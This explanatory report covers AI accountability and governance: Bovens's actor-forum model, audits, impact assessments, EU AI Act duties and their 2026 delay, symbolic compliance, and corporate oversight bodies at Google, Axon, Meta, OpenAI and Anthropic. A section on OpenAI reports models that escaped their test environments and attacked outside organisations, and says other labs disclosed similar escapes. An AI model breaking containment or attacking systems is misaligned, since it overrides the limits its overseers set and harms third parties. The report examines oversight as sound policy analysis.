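# Responsible AI as Governance: Oversight Bodies, Audits, Impact Assessments and Public Participation

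## What does it mean to hold an AI system to account?

Responsible AI refers to efforts to make organisations develop and use artificial intelligence safely, fairly and lawfully, and answer for the results when they do not. These systems range from software that sorts job applications or flags welfare claims as suspicious to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. At first the phrase mostly meant lists of principles, which companies, governments and professional bodies published in large numbers between about 2016 and 2019. Today it also covers boards that review decisions, auditors who check systems, assessments that organisations write before they start using a system, and procedures that give the people affected a say.

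### From principles to institutions

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published statements of principle, many of them similar (Mittelstadt, 2019, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*). An expert group advising the European Commission chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", which roughly means that someone can explain what the system does. In the same year 42 countries adopted principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The lists were much like the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have long shaped what doctors do.

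Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the resemblance to medicine was misleading. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work mostly for private companies, whose main fiduciary duty is to shareholders. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often in response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. Medicine's ethics committees and licensing boards apply general principles to hard cases, and a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working in most countries.

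The principles were also vague enough that people who disagreed about what they meant could all sign them. Fairness in hiring software could mean that the software ignores an applicant's sex and race, or that men and women get through at similar rates, and a tool can meet one definition while failing the other. Mittelstadt's most concrete evidence concerned codes of conduct in general. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation built the code into its culture and actively enforced it. That research covers many kinds of workplace, so it applies to AI principles only by analogy, though a separate study of the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, also found little effect on software engineers' day-to-day decisions.

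Mittelstadt called for binding accountability structures and independent auditing, but thought stronger legal mechanisms unlikely in the near term. Legislators acted sooner than Mittelstadt expected. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of hiring software. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), an overview by the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes other measures in place or under way by early 2024: a voluntary risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, compulsory audits of the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the EU AI Act, then close to adoption, which would require checks on high-risk systems before their release.

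### An actor and a forum

Most of these measures promise accountability, a word that Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration writing about the European Union, defined it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Researchers who study algorithms have since widely adopted this definition.

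*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that lets someone call that official to account. AI principles mostly expressed a hope for the virtue, while the newer institutions are attempts to create the mechanism.

The actor must be a person or an organisation, because software owes nobody an explanation and has nothing to lose. "Holding an AI system to account" is therefore shorthand for holding to account those who build and run it. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for NTIA, defines accountability this way, as a process of holding "entities answerable for the risks and/or harms" of their systems. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) at times treats the AI itself as the agent being questioned,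 but its two main cases ultimately concern the accountability of a company and a school district.

A forum can be a parliament, a court, a regulator, an audit office, a professional tribunal, a journalist or an association of clients. Different forums apply different tests, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. A court might ask whether using a hiring tool broke discrimination law, while a newspaper might ask whether the tool predicts anything.

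Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability must include consequences. Some held that reporting, explanation and debate are enough. Bovens insisted on at least the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. Consequences can include a ruined reputation or a veto as well as fines, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, can expose waste but usually cannot make an agency stop it, so they rely on a parliament to press the minister in charge.

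The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing documents does not meet it, because no particular forum has to examine them. NTIA made the same point about AI: "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." Consulting people before a decision does not meet it either, because Bovens holds that an actor accounts for its conduct afterward.

### A rejected applicant

A woman applies for an office job and is rejected the same evening. The employer uses an outside company's software to score applicants, and recruiters look only at those who score above a cut-off. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops or supplies the system (American documents usually say "developer"). The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The applicant is one of the affected people, those subject to the system's decisions, whether or not they use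 it themselves.

To hold an AI system to account, a person first has to know that it scored her. If nobody tells her, she has no reason to ask about it. This is one argument for a duty to notify people, which *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends.

Then she needs an actor to hold to account. The employer may point to the provider, and the provider may reply that it trained the model on the employer's information. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. Within a single organisation, a forum can avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation responsible and leaving the managers to work out who did what. Here there are two organisations, and each can blame the other unless a law or a contract specifies their respective obligations.

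Suppose the employer accepts that it owes her an answer. To give one, it needs records and an understanding of the tool. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats any record-keeping as a possible support for accountability, to the extent that it helps an actor give an account to a forum. The school district in Houston, Texas, did not understand its tool. Kun recounts that the district rated teachers with proprietary software that estimated their contribution to pupils' test results, and used the ratings to decide on pay rises and dismissals. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software arrived at a rating. The teachers won in court about a decade after the software was introduced, and the district stopped using it. The court was a forum with real power, but accountability had failed at the explanation stage, so teachers lived with unexplained scores for years.

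An explanation also has to meet some standard. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on large language models, lists standards as one of five elements of an accountability relation, along with the actor, the forum, the process of explanation and the implications that follow. If any of the five is missing, the framework treats the relation as absent. In American hiring, a familiar standard is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection method looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. A rejected applicant cannot check this herself because the rule requires the results of everyone who applied, so she depends on somebody with access to the data.

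If whoever reviews the hiring tool finds it biased, a court, a regulator or the employer still has to act on the finding, by ordering compensation, imposing a fine or dropping the software. Without that step, the applicant only gets an explanation of why she was rejected.

### Where the four structures fit

An impact assessment is a structured account, normally written before use, of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The employer in the example would write one before using the software on any applicant. Assessing a system in advance doesn't quite fit the idea that accountability looks backwards, but Bovens allowed that a parliament may make ministers defend their position before they leave for a negotiation, and that actors who expect criticism adjust their conduct early. An assessment can work in the same way, provided that a forum later holds the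 organisation to what it wrote. This condition matters because most schemes leave the organisation to assess itself, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told NTIA that "assessments are themselves not a form of accountability".

An audit examines a system or organisation systematically against stated criteria and reports the findings. It informs a forum but does not itself impose consequences. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes audits as producing information that forums must then work to understand and use. Goodman describes the same idea as a chain, in which documentation and disclosure feed evaluations and audits, which then feed liability, regulation and market pressure.

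Two hiring cases show how much accountability depends on who can impose consequences. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, a case that made headlines in 2018. The finding had reached people with the power to end the project. In 2020 outside researchers audited pymetrics, a seller of screening software, under an agreement that gave the company 30 days to deal with any bad findings before the researchers published them. The company passed, and Kun presents the case as a good example of accountability. Yet the only sanction available to the researchers was publishing the results. If the software had failed, they could have embarrassed the company, but only its clients, a regulator or a court could have imposed a heavier penalty.

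An oversight body is a board, committee, trust or authority whose job is to review decisions about AI. Its role is to act as the forum in Bovens's sense, so it must be able to get information, question the people responsible, and either impose a consequence or hand the matter to someone who can. A panel that only receives briefings cannot fill this role.

Public participation brings more people into the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) supports this by arguing that being harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. On that view, if the software wronged the rejected applicant, she can question the employer herself, without waiting for a regulator. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) redraws Bovens's pair of actor and forum as a triangle of actors, regulators and the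 public, with courts often settling disputes over harm.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats challenges from people with less power as demands for accountability, to which those in charge may respond by complying, negotiating a partial change, deflecting or refusing. Consulting people before launch may give them influence, but it makes them an accountability forum only if they can later ask what happened and the answer can have consequences. An organisation can also carry on as before after setting up oversight bodies, audits, impact assessments and public participation, a pattern researchers call symbolic compliance.

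### Who counts as an auditor

A first-party audit is an organisation's audit of itself, such as Amazon's internal review. A second-party audit is done by the organisation's customer or a contractor, and a third-party audit by an outsider independent of both. Firms that sell audits are harder to classify.

The meaning of "third party" in auditing is unsettled, and two papers from 2022 use it differently even though Raji is an author of both. Costanza-Chock and colleagues count any hired auditor as a second party and keep "third party" for people with no contract with the company under examination. Their example is the news organisation ProPublica, whose reporters analysed a system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at higher rates than white defendants. Raji and colleagues use "third party" for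 an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit, and they add that oversight by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. One of their examples is a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook itself engaged a non-profit organisation.

Calling an audit "third-party" has commercial value. When pymetrics advertised its audit this way, many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the stricter definition, it was a second-party audit, regardless of its quality.

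In practice, the terms evaluation, audit, assurance and certification also overlap. Evaluation is the broadest term and means any test or appraisal of a system by anyone, including the team that built it. An audit is an evaluation against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. Goodman reserves the word for independent evaluations, and Diakopoulos suggests that a product team checking its own work is doing "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. Assurance is the wider process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, according to an OECD catalogue of AI policies, and includes risk and impact assessments as well as audits. Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a particular standard, and an audit is one way to find out whether it does.

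## What do the main frameworks and laws require organisations to set up?

Organisations deciding what to set up often refer to four documents: the OECD's principles, NIST's risk management framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU AI Act. The first three are voluntary. The AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Separate rules cover US federal agencies and the developers of the most powerful models.

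### The voluntary frameworks

The OECD principles are the least demanding. Their accountability principle, as revised in 2024, says that those who build and use AI should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable and manage risk throughout a system's life. It does not specify an office or a document, and nobody checks compliance. The principles have mattered more as a source for legislators. For example, the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

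NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Mapping means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, measuring means testing for those harms, and managing means deciding what to do about them. Govern covers the institutions an organisation sets up to do this. The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, writes down who is responsible for what, trains those people, sets rules for software and data from outside suppliers, and plans how to retire systems safely. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Organisations can adopt as much or as little of the framework as they like, and NIST does not inspect or certify them.

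In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This would affect the Govern function, because one of its six categories concerns the diversity of the people who manage AI risk.

Following a voluntary framework can help a company defend itself legally. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

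ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard: it describes how to run an organisation and sets no performance targets for products. It requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess risks, assess its systems' impact on people and society, and go through a list of 38 controls, explaining in writing why it has left any out. It must also audit itself regularly and report the results to management. Unlike with NIST's framework, a company can pay a certification body to audit it against the standard and issue a certificate. The certificate covers only the management system, so a company with a sound process for finding and handling problems could hold one and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates.

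### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The second is AI that is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if product law already requires an outside check.

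The software that scored the rejected job applicant would fall in the first group. Its provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the tool, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tool must log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The provider must keep technical documentation for ten years and design the tool so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. Once the tool is on sale, the provider must collect data on its performance and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days.

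Article 17 of the Act requires providers to bring these duties together in a quality management system. It lists 13 things the system must contain, including procedures for testing, handling data, keeping records and dealing with regulators. The last is "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". The Act largely leaves providers to decide whom to appoint. It does not require a compliance officer or an ethics board, but a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

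The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must assign oversight of the tool to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the tool in use, keep the logs it controls, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of this. They can demand documents, order changes and take a system off the market. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The European Commission's AI Office takes over, with some exceptions, when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which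 amended the Act, also allows the AI Office to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

| | OECD principles | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | None | None, but some laws reward its use | None, unless a contract requires it | Binding |
| **Who is responsible** | "AI actors" in general | Executives and staff with documented roles | Top management and staff it assigns | Managers and staff named by the provider; trained overseers at the deployer |
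| **What they write down** | Enough to trace decisions | Policies, roles, an inventory of systems | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, reasons for omitting controls | Risk file, technical documentation, quality procedures, logs |
| **Who checks** | Nobody | The organisation | The organisation, and a certification body if it wants a certificate | Usually the provider before sale; authorities afterwards |
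| **Who can punish failure** | Nobody | Nobody | The certification body, by withdrawing the certificate | National authorities or the AI Office |

### Who checks a system before it goes on sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment. Some providers carry it out themselves, which makes it a first-party audit. Others must have it done by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments.

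For seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including hiring, credit, welfare and policing, *Article 43* requires providers to assess their own systems. No outsider has to review a hiring tool, for example, before an employer starts using it. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, reviews its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

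Biometric systems are the one partial exception. A provider that has fully applied the official technical standards can either assess itself or go to a notified body. If those standards don't exist yet, or the provider has applied only some of them, it has to use a notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

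AI in a regulated product goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. For many medical devices, that means assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows official standards, and the amended Act keeps this option if the manufacturer also follows standards covering all the AI requirements. Adding AI to a product therefore doesn't automatically require an outside assessment. The amendment removed machinery from this scheme, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

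A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. A system that keeps learning after its release can change without one if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### The 2026 delay

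The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment postponing them, which took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The main argument for waiting was that the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to a presentation released by the Council of the EU, the standards were first due in April 2025 and then in August 2026, while the standards bodies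 projected delivery in the second half of 2026. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that drafts could skip the usual formal vote as "an exceptional and temporary measure".

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced the first finished standard in July 2026. The standard covers quality management systems and, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, took legal effect on 14 October. Under the original deadline, providers of hiring software would have had to comply in August, before any standard had legal effect. Many national authorities and notified bodies were also not in place. Maria Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses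 between €68 million and €204 million. Telecoms companies wanted an even later start, a year after the standards were ready.

Nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, disagreed in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They argued that the EU could have helped companies with guidance and funded its regulators properly, and that reopening a law before it applied would teach companies to lobby against any obligation they disliked. The Commission had proposed the changes without a separate impact assessment, saying they were technical.

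EDRi's most concrete objection concerns the exemption for systems already on sale. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the deadline, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A later deadline exempts more systems, and providers have a reason to launch before it. The amendment also makes clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could go on using an exempt hiring tool indefinitely.

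The shortage of assessors is a weaker reason for delay than the shortage of standards. Providers of hiring, credit and welfare systems assess their own systems, so they don't need a notified body. The missing standards did affect them, but following a standard is voluntary, and a provider can show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The delay spares companies the cost and uncertainty of proving compliance without standards, while applicants and claimants wait another 16 months for protection.

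### Complying on paper

The hiring-software company could do everything the Act requires, with a risk file, a quality manual, a list of responsible managers and a signed declaration. Its tool might still mark women down for no good reason, even if everyone who signed the documents believes that it does not.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied the same problem in employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to work out what counted as compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), based on a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman described how employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. These demonstrated good faith, but managers could often go on hiring and promoting much as before, a pattern called symbolic compliance.

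Edelman's later work is more worrying for anyone designing AI rules. Edelman and colleagues studied federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether it worked. Employers had in effect helped to set the standard by which courts judged them. The AI Act gives providers a similar opportunity, because it requires them to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level and lets them judge first what is acceptable. The Texas defence goes further by writing some of that judicial deference into the statute.

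Some structures do change outcomes, however. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over about three decades and compared their diversity measures. Making particular people responsible, for example through a committee or a full-time post, led to the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management. Diversity training for managers was among the least effective measures. If AI governance works similarly, the duty to name responsible people is more useful than it looks, and the Act's duty on staff training, which the 2026 amendment softened, may be less useful.

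Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had grown rapidly in Britain's hospitals, universities and local government since the 1980s. Power argued that when auditors cannot easily judge the work itself, they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into being easy to audit. In some organisations a compliance department produces the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before, and in others people change their work to suit what auditors can measure. Either way, the audit provides reassurance, and when something goes wrong the usual response is to demand more audits. The book mainly interprets how auditing spread and doesn't measure how often audits failed.

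Parts of the AI Act closely fit Power's description. Under *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. But it can also access the data used to train and test the system, and must run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Power's criticism applies more strongly to self-assessed systems, because the provider checks its own controls and no outsider tests the system before sale.

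Record-keeping can also change the work it documents. *Accountability Capture* develops this idea from the work of Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that computers can track an activity only after someone has broken it into recordable units and rearranged the work to fit. The people doing the work then start to act with the record in mind. The same can happen when an organisation records how it builds and uses an algorithm. Overseers then see only the parts of the work that fit the form.

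The paper's survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems gives this some support. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was an improvement. Some reported that staff had become more careful. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so the figures are a rough guide at best, but evasion seems common enough for auditors to look for it.

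The best reply to these objections is that documentation can be useful later, whatever the motive for producing it. In Houston, a duty to document the teacher-rating software would have given the teachers' lawyers records to request. Under the AI Act, a provider that writes down a risk and ignores it creates evidence against itself, and giving misleading information to the authorities carries a separate fine. An employee who thinks a tool is biased can point to the company's own procedure, and EU whistleblower law protects staff who report breaches. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

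This can go wrong, as it did in Edelman's court cases, where the paperwork protected the employer. The outcome depends on whether the court or regulator checks that a procedure worked or only that it existed. Automatic logs are more useful than policy documents for checking whether it worked, since they show what the tool did to each applicant. Someone also has to check, and only 11% of the respondents in *Accountability Capture* said that anyone outside their organisation had queried or challenged its records.

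Outsiders are more likely to ask for a record if they know it exists, but the 2026 amendment weakened public disclosure. A provider can decide that a system used in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to end the requirement to register such systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but, as EDRi points out, removed the provider's reasons and the countries of sale from the public entry. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but a researcher or a rejected applicant can see only that the provider exempted itself.

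## Can a company's own oversight body stop it?

A risk file is of little use unless someone reads it and can act on it. Because most such files never leave the company, the first people who could act are its own overseers. Several technology companies have set up boards, trusts and committees to oversee their use of AI. Whether such a body can stop anything depends mostly on five powers:

- Who appoints and removes the members? Managers who can replace their overseers can pick friendlier ones.
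- What may the members see? They cannot question a plan that nobody has shown them.
- Can they veto a decision, or only advise against it?
- May they publish their views? Publicity is often the only sanction open to a body without a veto.
- Who pays for their work, and can the payer cut them off?

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Google | Nothing | Planned one report, never wrote it |
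| Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Nothing | Reports and public dissents |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta at first, later the board itself | Meta's decisions on single posts | Its decisions and policy advice |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board (in November 2023) | The board itself | Anything, by replacing the chief executive | Whatever it chose to |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (since 2024) | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The release of a model | Little, since its proceedings are confidential |
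| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | The sitting trustees | Nothing directly, but it elects most directors | Little so far |

### Boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss hard questions about AI, such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. It did so by adding a note to the blog post it had used to create the council.

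The board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had more influence. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. Axon kept to that decision for about six years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

Most of Axon's original board had left long before then. The board had spent about a year discussing a plan to mount Tasers on police drones, and in spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a use the board had not reviewed. Within days, nine of the 12 members resigned in protest, and Axon paused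 the project.

The public row apparently stopped the plan after the board's vote had failed to. It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed, since the idea of armed drones in schools also drew plenty of criticism from outside the board. Members who resign also can't use that form of pressure again, and Axon later set up a new advisory council with different members.

### A veto over single posts

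Meta's Oversight Board is harder to get rid of. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, so managers cannot take the money back after a decision they dislike. They can still refuse to add more, and the board has needed more: Meta added $150 million in 2022. The trustees may remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases.

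Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads should be allowed, including posts that automated systems have removed. Meta must carry out these decisions unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up. Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

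Single rulings also reach very few people. In 2021 users sent the board more than a million appeals and it issued 20 decisions, 14 of them against Meta. Its policy advice could affect far more people, and by the board's own count Meta has acted on roughly three quarters of it. But in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board, which had no power to reverse these changes, complained that April that Meta had announced them hastily and had published nothing about whether it first checked their effects on human rights.

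The board has also struggled to get information, despite having secure funding and a real veto. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year the board learned important facts about the company from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents. The report described "cross-check", a programme that spared prominent users from the normal enforcement of the rules. The board then said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about the programme.

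### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

On paper, OpenAI's board in November 2023 was the most powerful body in the table. It governed a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The directors chose their own successors, owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors behind it were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

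The episode is weak evidence on whether a board can stop a dangerous product, because accounts of its cause differ. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed it for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, says that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions and that directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If Toner is right, even directors with the power to fire the chief executive could not rely on being told about a major product.

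The episode showed that a board's lawful decision can fail within a week when staff and investors oppose it. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. The directors also never explained their reasons in enough detail to persuade the staff, and a fuller explanation might have kept the support of some of them.

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, initially with Altman as a member. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can hold back a model until OpenAI has dealt with its safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's role a condition of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Soon afterwards, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release. He declined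 to answer, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

### The warnings before the break-outs

On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, the models broke out of their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

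OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers find flaws. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that Pusateri accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had already slowed some of its AI development. But the outside researchers told the *Times* that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed employees' messages and users' chat logs.

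The reporters had seen the emails, so the warnings are hard to doubt. It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so the problem goes beyond one company's managers.

A committee with a veto over releases might not have helped, because these models caused the damage during testing. The warnings also went to executives with a launch date to meet. Employees told the *Times* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. After the attacks, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release one called GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported in 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

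### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its October filing to go public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes how two groups share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), in practice the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders' share decides the other three. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

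The trustees appoint their own successors, for renewable one-year terms. This gives them more independence than Google's or Axon's advisers had, but they still have ties to the company. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Trustees can also move to jobs at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Trustees who might later want a job at Anthropic have a reason to be lenient with it, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was.

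The best account of the trustees' access to information is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), though the three lawyers who wrote it helped design the trust and so have an interest in presenting it well. It describes a broad right to request whatever the trustees reasonably need. Anthropic may withhold some information, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions. One is transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the company's charter.

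Sources differ on whether the trust has a veto. A *Wall Street Journal* report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says it can block important decisions. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original announcement, mentions only a right to notice and the power over directors, and adds that the trust should stay out of day-to-day decisions. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the October filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would therefore probably have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

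That takes time and requires the trust's board seats to be filled. One of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. During those months the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors were only three of the six serving, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties.

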